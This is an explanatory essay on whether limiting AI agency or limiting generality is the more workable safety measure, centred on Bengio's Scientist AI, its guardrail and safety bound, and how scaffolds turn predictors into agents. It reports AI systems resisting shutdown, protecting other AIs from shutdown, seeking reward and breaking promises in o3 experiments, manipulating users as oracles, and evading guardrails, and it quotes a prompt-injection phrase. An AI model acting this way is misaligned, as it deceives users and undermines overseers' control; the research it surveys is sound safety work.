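# Limiting what AI systems may do or limiting how broad they are: which safety measure is more workable?

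## Agency and generality as two separate things to limit

One of the main worries in AI safety is loss of control, in which an AI system works towards an end that nobody intended and people can no longer stop it. Many researchers think this danger is greatest with a system that is highly capable, can take on almost any task (generality) and acts without waiting for instructions (agency). A developer who agrees does not have to give up all three properties. Some researchers would keep the generality and build systems that answer questions but pursue no goals. Others would let systems act on their own, as driverless cars do, provided that each one stays in a single field.

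The proposals to limit agency and to limit generality both rest on an argument about goals, which Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, has made with several groups of co-authors. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that staying switched on and gaining control over one's surroundings help with almost any goal. A system with an ordinary goal may therefore come to resist shutdown, even if nobody designed it to be malicious. The argument requires a system that has goals and is capable enough in several fields (persuasion, hacking, long-term planning) for its resistance to succeed. If the system lacks either the goals or the breadth, the argument no longer holds, or is at least weaker.

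### Definitions, and a system for each combination

Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing and taking actions with little human direction. Computer scientists have never agreed on a definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, the oldest from a 1995 textbook, and found that all of them included autonomy, some effect on an environment and some kind of goal. A later survey, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), used 21 works to compile a list of attributes, including complex goals and the ability to coordinate with other systems.

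Generality is the range of different tasks and fields in which a system performs well. Some definitions of an agent don't mention it, which is one reason to treat agency and generality separately. How general a system is also depends on what counts as performing well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite a definition of breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so the same system counts as narrower when the target is higher. A chatbot might be general if the target is a first-year student's performance but rather narrow if it is a specialist's. Capability is how well a system does a given task. A chess engine that beats every living player is highly capable at chess but has almost no generality.

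Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four real systems, which cover the combinations of agency and generality fairly well. Their scales run from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy scale from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. "Efficacy" combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people.

| Combination | System scored | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
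|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little agency, narrow (a chess engine) | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Little agency, general (a question-answering model) | ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Much agency, narrow (a driverless car) | Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Much agency, general (a general agent) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The Waymo car scores higher than the general agent in the last row on autonomy and efficacy, though the scores are rough judgements from April 2025 and that agent is now an old model. The car moves a heavy object through a street full of people and cannot undo its mistakes. Yet it is hard to see how it could take control of anything beyond itself, and that intuition accounts for most of the appeal of limiting generality.

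The two language models have the same score for generality but differ on everything else. They are different models, so tools do not explain the whole gap, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a single model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and surroundings people give it. Agency therefore depends partly on the set-up as well as on the model.

AlphaGo is hard to classify because it chooses its own moves and plays to win, which sounds like agency, but it can affect only the position on a board. The word "agency" covers several things, and the two main schemes for thinking about dangerous AI separate them in different ways.

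### Three pillars, or three overlapping properties

Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency. The first is affordances, the actions open to a system, such as sending messages, running code or moving a vehicle. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has no affordances, however intelligent they are. An AI system that can only exchange text with its operators has a few, because it may be able to persuade them to do things. Internet access adds many more.

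Goal-directedness, the next pillar, is a system's tendency to prefer some outcomes in the world and to choose outputs that bring them about. Bengio and colleagues put this in terms of symmetry: given two outcomes, with all else equal, a goal-directed system favours one. A chess engine, for example, favours winning. A program that classifies photographs as cats or dogs has no such preference if it merely learns to fit its probabilities to the data, but it acquires one if a programmer artificially gives cats twice the weight. A language model that has only learned the patterns of human text is not goal-directed on this account. Developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards by training it on people's ratings of its answers. Even without that training, it can serve a goal if somebody writes the goal into the text it has to continue.

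The remaining pillar is intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason from it. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore prevent most kinds of loss of control. They credit the idea to the researcher David Krueger.

This argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it. It covers most but not all loss-of-control risks, and it does not cover misuse, because a person who asks a system with no goals for a weapon design supplies the goal. The pillars differ in how far a developer can cut them. A system needs some affordances to give answers and some intelligence to make them useful. Only goal-directedness could, in principle, be removed entirely and still leave a useful system. That makes it the natural target for Scientist AI, the proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a broadly knowledgeable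 system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. They would also limit its affordances to reporting those probabilities, because agency comes in degrees and they want some redundancy.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reinterprets the abbreviation AGI, which normally stands for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, he argues that the most acute risks arise when all three are high, a combination he said was then unique to humans. He considers systems that lack one of the three more manageable and would subject them to lighter legal liability. His examples are a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow; a highly capable general system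 that is passive; and a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but weak.

The two three-part schemes overlap less than they appear to. Bengio and colleagues treat narrowness as a restriction on intelligence, not as a pillar of its own. Aguirre treats breadth as a separate property, so a system can be both superhuman and narrow. Suppose a company builds a system that designs drugs better than any chemist and runs its own laboratory robots. Aguirre's scheme puts it outside the danger zone because it lacks generality. On the other scheme, all three pillars are still partly present, since the system has a goal, robots, and plenty of intelligence in one place. Bengio and colleagues allow that people might operate such systems safely if the limits on their abilities make the risk small enough. They add that narrowness cannot entirely remove the risks of agency, and that several narrow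 systems could collude. Their scheme seems more useful for this case because it leads people to examine whether the system has knowledge that would help it deceive or escape, which the label "narrow" does not settle.

Another disagreement concerns a question-answering system that has hidden preferences about how the world turns out. By Aguirre's measure it is passive because it takes no independent action, though he describes the concept of a passive system driven by its own goals as "in tension". Bengio and colleagues would call it goal-directed and worry about it, because its answers are affordances, or ways to affect the world.

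### The two strategies, and two meanings of "narrow"

Limiting agency here means training a general, highly capable system to have no goals and allowing it only to give answers. Limiting generality means letting a system have goals and the means to pursue them, but only within one domain.

"Within one domain" can refer to narrow competence or narrow permission. Narrow competence means that a system is capable in one field and weak elsewhere, while narrow permission limits where a system is allowed to act, whatever else it can do. A chess program has narrow competence because it can only play chess. A large language model that an airline connects only to its booking system has narrow permission but keeps all its other abilities. Bengio and colleagues make this distinction without using the labels. They describe training a system on limited data for one task, or distilling it from a general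 model (transferring part of the larger model's skill to a smaller one). They separately describe restricting a system's actions to its field, such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot.

The difference matters most when someone wants to remove the limit. Connecting another tool can be enough to widen a system's permissions, whereas widening its competence takes new training. Narrowing permissions reduces a system's affordances, which are a key part of agency. The airline has therefore limited its model's agency but not its generality, even though everyone involved will probably call the product narrow AI. Some arguments for narrow systems rely on the safety of chess engines, and those arguments do not automatically apply to products like this one.

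One informal conjecture is that an AI system can fully excel at any two of generality, agency and alignment (doing what people want it to do) only by compromising the third. A pure question-answerer gives up agency, a driverless car gives up generality, and a fully general agent gives up alignment. The conjecture is a handy way to remember the options, but it has no proof. It rests on a few present-day designs, which fit just as well with the simpler explanation that nobody has yet worked out how to align a general agent. Better methods might remove the trade-off. The claim about the three pillars is more modest, namely that removing one of them is enough for most of the protection.

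### From oracles to predictors

The idea of a powerful system that only answers questions goes back at least to 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Re: Passive AI*, a message to the mailing list SL4, that a wise questioner could use early answers to make later steps safer. He also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a benevolent system that transforms the world. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, credits him with the term "oracle AI". An early critique, *Dreams of Friendliness*, argued that an oracle may give no warning when an answer would have terrible consequences if it does not weigh those consequences by the same values as the person asking.

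In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed possible methods of controlling an oracle, a system that acts only by answering questions, and found considerable challenges even there. The central one, according to Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), is that most oracles would have a motive to gain more control over the world by manipulating their users through the content of their answers. The oracle in these papers is a confined agent with something like preferences, and safety depends on the confinement holding.

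Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in 2012 that this picture left out a simpler possibility. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example, Google Maps. Google Maps plans routes far better than he could, but it does not try to maximise a "utility", or score for states of the world. It works out the options and displays them. Karnofsky called such a system a tool and saw no need to confine it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the proposed system was still a kind of oracle, one that makes plans and does not modify itself.

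Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later collected the difficulties. A system might steer its users towards easy questions, people might misuse a safe system, or a system might change the world to make it easier to predict. A system could do the last of these just to make its answers more accurate, without seeking power, so "just answer accurately" can itself be a dangerous goal if the system is free to choose how to achieve it.

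Scientist AI responds to that difficulty. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the older work as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They propose instead to train the contained system without any signal that depends on the effects of its answers, so that it is very unlikely to form preferences at all. They distinguish predicting agents from being one, as a historian can explain how a swindler thinks and forecast the next swindle without being a swindler. They concede that their guarantees do not stop people from using the trained predictor as part of an agentic system.

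Narrow AI did not begin with a similar debate. Until a few years ago, nearly all working AI was narrow, and whether to keep it narrow became a pressing question only once general models began to compete with it. Eric Drexler's proposal to get broad ability from many specialised services is part of the case for narrow systems.

### Three tests

Either limit could work on paper and fail in use, so it helps to fix in advance what working would mean.

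Competitiveness is how close a limited system comes to an unlimited one in useful work per dollar. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivalry between companies and between countries selects for systems that are more agentic and autonomous. A developer who accepts an expensive limit may lose customers to one who does not.

A limit is enforceable if an outsider, such as a regulator, can define it, check that a developer keeps to it and act on a breach. Aguirre wants hard limits that are as unambiguous as possible. He thinks this is feasible for the amount of computation that goes into a system, but concedes that hard limits are more difficult to define for AGI. Inspectors would need an agreed measure of both "passive" and "narrow" before they could apply either term.

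Resistance to circumvention is how much effort it takes to undo a limit after it is in place. The developer, a user or a thief with a stolen copy might undo it, or in the worst case the system might do so unaided. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. By contrast, a user can't turn a chess engine into a negotiator by asking it questions. However, a general model that is only permitted to do narrow tasks may need just a new connection to do others.

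The tests also affect one another. The more people lose by complying with a limit, the stronger their motive to evade it, and the more cheating a regulator has to catch.

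## Training a broadly knowledgeable predictor that has no goals

No developer deliberately gives a language model the goal of staying switched on, so whether Scientist AI can be built without goals depends on where a model's goals come from.

### How ordinary training may produce goals

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of human text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to produce outputs that score well with human raters or with an automatic grader, such as one that runs tests on its code. Bengio and colleagues argue that both stages can create implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the system's outputs.

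Pretraining may give a model goals, because the people who write the text have goals and a model that imitates them well may acquire these too. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of "peer-preservation", in which AI systems disobey instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds it hard to see what reward a system could gain from this, whereas humans commonly protect others like themselves. This is an argument by elimination, so someone may still find another explanation.

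The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues describes two ways reinforcement learning can go wrong. The developer may reward something slightly different from what they want (goal misspecification), or the system may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later (goal misgeneralisation). In the worst case, the system takes control of the scoring and then has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since that would end the rewards.

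*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides fairly direct evidence on whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it expects its grader to reward. The two coincide in ordinary training, so behaviour alone cannot separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model had learned about each party. They generated about 4,600 documents (memos, news articles, style guides) for each party's supposed preference. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. They trained one copy of the model on that set and another copy on the reverse. No document showed an AI system obeying either party, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much the two copies'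 code differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

They applied this to four snapshots, from early to late, of a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained for capability and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each snapshot to cover three features of coding style, all six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law) and both directions. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

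Another test was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
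|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate of breaking promises before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do this. It mostly stopped when it had learned that the grader cared about honesty. A second task, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

The evidence has limits, most of which Højmark and colleagues point out. It comes from one run of one model family on short programming tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The snapshots were also unfinished models. Trying to please a grader is not the same as wanting to survive, and the experiment did not test whether imitation produces goals. But the experiment does show a system learning to aim at its score, and doing so more as training went on. Scientist AI would not use that kind of score.

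### Turning "X" into "source S said X"

The 2025 proposal had two main parts, a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions from them. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build the system. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presented the 2026 paper as a formal safety case. That paper focuses on the Predictor, the system's trained core, which returns the probability that a statement is true in a given context.

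The Predictor would learn from much the same raw text as a language model, but software would first rewrite that text in a step called epistemic contextualisation, which sorts every record into one of two forms. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that has actually run, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something, with details such as the venue and date.

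The Flat Earth Society's FAQ, for example, states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would record that the Society stated this in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim is. It would record greetings and matters of taste in the same way, so "Hello!", which cannot be true or false, would become "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be.

An ordinary language model trained on a threat learns to write more text like it, whereas the Predictor should learn that somebody made a threat and then have to explain why. The same rewriting step might also weaken prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model will read, because "ignore previous instructions" would reach the Predictor only as something somebody wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect partial protection at best, since an attacker could also corrupt the rewriting software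 or a large part of the training data.

A system that learned only who said what might predict people's statements very well but still be poor at judging what is true. The design therefore requires the Predictor to also estimate whether the claims are true. Whenever a record shows that somebody asserted X, the possible explanations for the record must include the truth of X, which is a latent variable, meaning that the system never observes it and has to infer it.

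In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio used the claim that the Earth is flat as an example. Even if a great many people say it, the system need not conclude that it is true, because "these people belong to a group with a shared false belief" fits better with everything else known about the planet. A user who wants the truth asks about the factual statement, "the Earth is flat", and gets the probability that it is true, rather than the probability that a given person says it.

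It is unclear how well this would work far from mathematics and measurement. In history, politics or psychology, almost every record is a communication act, so the Predictor would rarely see a factual statement with a known answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that the compulsory latent variables give the training process something to adjust even there. They also expect training to favor facts as explanations, since a single fact can account for statements by many speakers in many settings. They call this an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as asking about the same claim in both forms, in paraphrase and in translation, to check whether the answers are consistent. A falsehood that everyone repeats and nobody has checked would be a hard case, because the simplest explanation of the data would be that it is true.

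### The probability that the Predictor aims at

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior, meaning the probabilities before any evidence comes in, and updates it on the data. Here the prior covers possible causal models of the world in the form of computer programs, and shorter programs get more weight. If D is the training data, x the context of a question and y the statement at issue, the target is

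P(y | x, D),

the probability of y given the context and the data.

In this design, an answer is "honest" if it depends on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and not on what will happen once somebody hears it. An honest answer can still be wrong, for example because there is too little data.

The training objective measures how far the Predictor is from its target, the posterior. It has to be zero at the posterior and above zero everywhere else. Because there is a single best solution, more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to it. According to the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI therefore becomes safer and more accurate with more computing power. In the o3 run, by contrast, reward-seeking grew with more training. However, nobody can compute the posterior exactly for anything as complex as the real world, so a great deal depends on how good the approximation is.

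The errors that matter most for safety are confident ones. Bengio and colleagues define them using a margin. With a 10% margin, the Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the true posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that the share of questions with such failures shrinks towards zero as training continues, assuming that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask it. Whether a real network would converge this way needs to be tested by experiment.

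For harder questions, a second trained component called the Explainer proposes latent statements to consider, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Suppose the question is whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, and the Explainer proposes "the main trial was properly randomised". With invented numbers, the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.7. It gives the claim about the drug a probability of 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.4 if it is false. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. A real system would sample several sets of statements and average the results. People can read the statements afterwards, much as they might read a sketch of a proof.

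### Training without regard to consequences

Most of the safety argument rests on consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of using the model's outputs. This rule covers the objective, the procedure that adjusts the network and the choice between saved versions. A developer may not choose a version because its forecasts led to better results. Nor may they choose one because it proved more accurate after release, since a forecast can prove accurate by causing the outcome it predicts.

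The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, but the rule forbids selecting a Predictor because of those consequences. If developers observe what its answers led to, they can add those observations as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a later training run. This leaves a slow feedback loop in which one generation's answers can affect the next generation's training data, but the current run does not reward the Predictor for influencing that loop.

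The formal version of the rule uses a symmetry. If we relabel the possible futures by swapping those with equal prior probability, while keeping the past fixed, consequence-invariant training treats a Predictor and its relabelled version identically. A developer who rewarded the Predictor for bringing about one future over another, equally likely one would break this symmetry.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line, one step at a time, where each published forecast influences the next step. To steer the marker to +5, for example, a system would push it right whenever it is below 5 and left whenever it is above. The mirror image of that policy steers to −5, so a Predictor that obeys the symmetry cannot follow either one. It could still steer to 0, which is its own mirror image, a gap Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A half-trained Predictor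 can also break the symmetry through lopsided errors, so the requirement applies to the training process, not to every Predictor it produces. An outsider would struggle to confirm the property by questioning the finished system.

### The guardrail and its threshold

A scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, calls the Predictor and controls what happens to its answers. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold calls the Predictor again to estimate the probability that the answer would cause harm, and blocks it if that probability is too high. This check, called a guardrail, could also screen the actions of other companies' agents.

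The designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. The software uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of this event if the system releases the answer, and the probability if the system withholds it. The software converts both probabilities into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtracts the second from the first. If the increase reaches a threshold, α, the system returns "no prediction" instead of the answer.

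Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold α is 1. An answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, so the system releases it. An answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.5% adds about 1.6, so the guardrail blocks it. Log-odds are most sensitive near zero and near certainty, and less sensitive in between. An answer that raises the risk by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%, adds only about 0.85, so this threshold would let it through. Whoever sets α therefore needs to know roughly how high the background risk is.

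The method also assumes saying nothing is the safe option, which may be false for a medical system in an emergency. Many small increases in risk can add up, so Bengio and colleagues define a further limit, A_safe, on the total increase over a whole deployment. They assume a guardrail using the perfect posterior would stay within that limit, and say designers would have to check this assumption for each use.

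Describing the harmful event is also difficult. The paper concedes that finding a description that withstands optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. It argues, however, that the Predictor is never trained to pursue or avoid the described event. An imperfect description therefore weakens the guardrail but does not give the Predictor a bad goal.

### The safety bound

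Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same procedure could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem limits how likely training is to produce one:

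probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

We can sort all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce into narrow bands by their score on the training objective, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

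The proof is short. At any step of training, the Predictor lies in some band, where the dangerous share is at most C_bad times its starting value, which is itself at most R_shell. The dangerous share in each band is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell, and averaging over the bands gives the result. The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many underestimates of risk that all further the same plan, and most errors further no plan at all. They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors.

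An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that the errors are independent. Suppose that a harmful plan can succeed only if the guardrail underestimates the risk on 20 separate occasions, and that one in ten Predictors makes any given error. If the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Even if training multiplies that share by 1,000, it is still a negligible 10⁻¹⁷.

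Now suppose that one flaw causes all 20 errors, such as a wrong interpretation of a technical phrase that appears in all 20 questions. If one Predictor in ten has the flaw, each error is as common as before, but one Predictor in ten is now dangerous.

| What causes the 20 underestimates (invented numbers) | R_shell | Bound if C_bad is 1 | Bound if C_bad is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent errors, each in one Predictor in ten | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
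| One shared flaw, in one Predictor in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| One shared flaw, in one Predictor in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | None, as the product is above 1 |

The paper also gives a more extreme example with independent errors. A guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users, and one Predictor in a hundred makes any single error. The chance of all 10,000 errors is then 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence, since R_shell is the actual share of dangerous Predictors, however their errors arise. That is correct, but it means that 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which does depend on independence, is no evidence about R_shell. A single network answers all 10,000 questions with the same weights, so one would expect shared flaws.

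According to the paper's appendix, the estimate of rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary a great deal while barely worsening its training score. The design's requirement that training give real weight to questions about harm helps, because a Predictor with a shared flaw on those questions should score worse, though how much worse is unknown.

Neither number can be computed in practice. Researchers could search a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it. The bands that matter most are also the hardest to sample, because a network with random weights almost never predicts well. Researchers therefore can't draw random networks and count the dangerous ones among the good predictors.

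Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result in the same paper. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and a guardrail using the posterior is adequate, the finished system is safe in the limit. The theorem adds protection while the Predictor is still imperfect, as any real Predictor always will be.

### Three objections and the replies

Training might produce a network that contains an inner optimiser, a learned process that searches for ways to achieve a goal the training objective did not include. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. An inner optimiser would still need a coordinated series of underestimates to get its plan past the guardrail, and they argue that networks that produce such a series are rare in every band. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which hampers any plan that depends on earlier steps.

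But an inner optimiser could be a shared cause of all 20 underestimates in the example, so the long odds against 20 coincidences do not apply to it. The reply then depends on the claim that random networks seldom contain such a mechanism and that training does not favour it. On the second point, Højmark and colleagues observe that a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model with the intended aims, so training cannot penalise it. A Predictor with a hidden aim could similarly score well by answering accurately until a wrong answer would serve that aim. The comparison is imperfect because the o3 run rewarded the model for completing tasks, whereas a fixed dataset does not reward the Predictor for changing anything.

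Another objection is that predictions can make themselves true. Suppose that a trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the risk is 5%, but if it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the risk is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a system with a preference could choose the outcome it liked without losing accuracy.

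The 2025 proposal dealt with this by asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which Scientist AI does not exist or has no effect. The 2026 paper has the Predictor treat the publication of an answer as an outside intervention and estimate what would follow from each possible answer. The scaffold then looks for answers that would still be right after publication. If there are several, it chooses between them by written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower risk of harm. If there are none, it takes the answer that comes closest. This seems a good but partial reply, because somebody still has to decide between a calm forecast and an alarming one, although they do so in code that others can read.

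The remaining objection is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. A capable system may have information that its answers do not reveal. For example, a system monitoring a vault might detect that a thief is feeding the camera old footage. Asked whether the vault is secure, it could report what it has detected or what a guard watching the screen would conclude. If guards marked its answers during training, both policies would have earned the same marks.

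Scientist AI partly addresses this problem because its training data distinguishes "the vault is secure" from "a guard would say the vault is secure" from the start. The Explainer also has to put its reasons into words, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each one, so a plausible but false chain of reasons should conflict with other probabilities and worsen the training score. This method cannot reach knowledge that the network is unable to express in words, and the paper acknowledges that the problem is not fully resolved. In the conference keynote *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, and that this is enough for safety. For a guardrail, it is enough only if the missing knowledge shows up as uncertainty, which the software can treat as a reason to refuse. If the guardrail leaves out a danger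 without showing uncertainty, it will approve the action, as it would if it lied.

### What the paper leaves open

The guarantee covers a Predictor that has acquired hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues list a good deal that they do not establish:

- protection from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power
- protection from people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm
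- whether the posterior itself recognises the relevant dangers
- what happens if somebody rigs the prior or the dataset to steer the answers
- safety against adversarial questions and prompt injection
- the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor
- whether the guarantee survives when several Predictors interact
- a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge
- how accurate the Predictor would be with finite data and computing power.

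The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the training data contains no hint of a hazard, a Predictor could match the posterior perfectly, count as safe under the theorem and still approve an action that causes a disaster.

### What exists so far, and what critics say

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It lists requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no finished algorithm, although everything later in the design depends on that step. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, because the goals that model had imitated would carry over. Researchers could still retrain an existing model on rewritten data as a cheaper trial, which the paper suggests might provide evidence about accuracy and safety. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first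 working products in 2027.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach is very close to current designs and would not take a decade. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics doubt it would be so technically solid in practice. They also think it may come too late, given how fast the leading models are advancing and how much it costs to match them. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favorable and treats the Predictor as one useful component to combine with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system.

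Detailed independent criticism is scarce. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a short post on LessWrong, responds to the 2025 proposal but does not cover the later bound. It mainly argues that a system that never acts would be a poor scientist, because a learner cannot distinguish causes from correlations unless it makes causal assumptions or can intervene and see what changes. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's objection also seems too strong for questions that people have already investigated, because the training data would include the results of their experiments. It has more force at the frontier of research, where someone would have to run new experiments and give the system the results.

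The post also warns that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The Predictor only rates statements, so the plan would have to come from elsewhere, but the Predictor could honestly give a high probability to the statement that such an agent would succeed. The post's last concern is that training on human text brings back the human characters that the design is meant to exclude. The rewriting step is intended to prevent this, but nobody has yet published a test of whether it does.

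## How a system without goals is turned into an agent

The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues does not cover what people build around the finished Predictor. The simplest such addition is a loop. A person states a goal and describes the situation, and the model predicts what an agent with that goal would do next. Ordinary software carries out that action and adds the result to the description for the next prediction. The software repeats this until it reaches the goal or somebody stops it.

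The Predictor only rates statements, so something else, such as an ordinary language model, has to suggest the actions. Suppose a shop owner wants to clear some stock by Friday. The software could use the Predictor to estimate how likely it is that a good sales manager would cut prices next. This copies a person, so the agent should be roughly as good as the imagined manager. Or the software could use the Predictor to estimate how likely the stock is to sell out after each possible action, and choose the action with the highest estimate. In an invented example, the Predictor might give 55% for a price cut, 70% for an email to old customers and 80% for a false announcement that the manufacturer has closed, so the software would choose the false announcement.

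All three answers can be honest. The Predictor has no preference about Friday's sales, because the preference is in the line of code that picks the largest number. The software also provides affordances, and its record of results serves as the memory the Predictor lacks. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that feeding observations back in could give the system situational awareness, or knowledge of its own place in the world. They also warned that picking plans with a high chance of success might mimic reward maximisation and bring back dangerous subgoals such as self-preservation. An accurate Predictor will forecast no sales by an agent that is switched off, so the code may favour plans that keep the agent running.

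The designers consider some of these loops legitimate. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues put whatever agency a system needs into the scaffold, where people can read the code and a guardrail can check each step. This has an advantage over an agent that learned its goals in training, because the goal is written down and people can delete the loop without changing the Predictor. However, their rule that a scaffold must choose by explicit, audited criteria binds only developers who adopt it.

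### Who can add agency, and at what cost

Besides building a scaffold, a developer can train the model further by rewarding it for completing tasks, or add tools and memory to a product one at a time.

| Route | Who can take it | Access needed | Cost next to the original training | Effect on the 2026 safety bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold around an unchanged model | Any user | The interface | Very small: some engineering time, then a charge for each query | Still applies to the Predictor, but not to the agent |
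| Further training that rewards success | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the weights (the model's learned numbers) | The weights, or a paid service for retraining the model | Usually a fraction, but it takes computing power, expertise and tasks that software can mark | No longer applies, because the training signal depends on consequences |
| Gradual addition of tools and memory | The developer, or a company that builds on the model | Control of the product | Small at each step | Still applies to the Predictor, but not to the product |

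The scaffold is the hardest of these to prevent because it needs the least access. How much it matters depends on how good an agent it produces.

### Why the loops of 2023 failed, and what changed

People tried to turn GPT-4 into an agent within weeks of its release in March 2023. Programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI had the model split a goal into tasks, attempt them and write further tasks based on the results. These programs attracted enormous attention but rarely finished long tasks. They tended to repeat steps, lose track of the goal or build on an early mistake.

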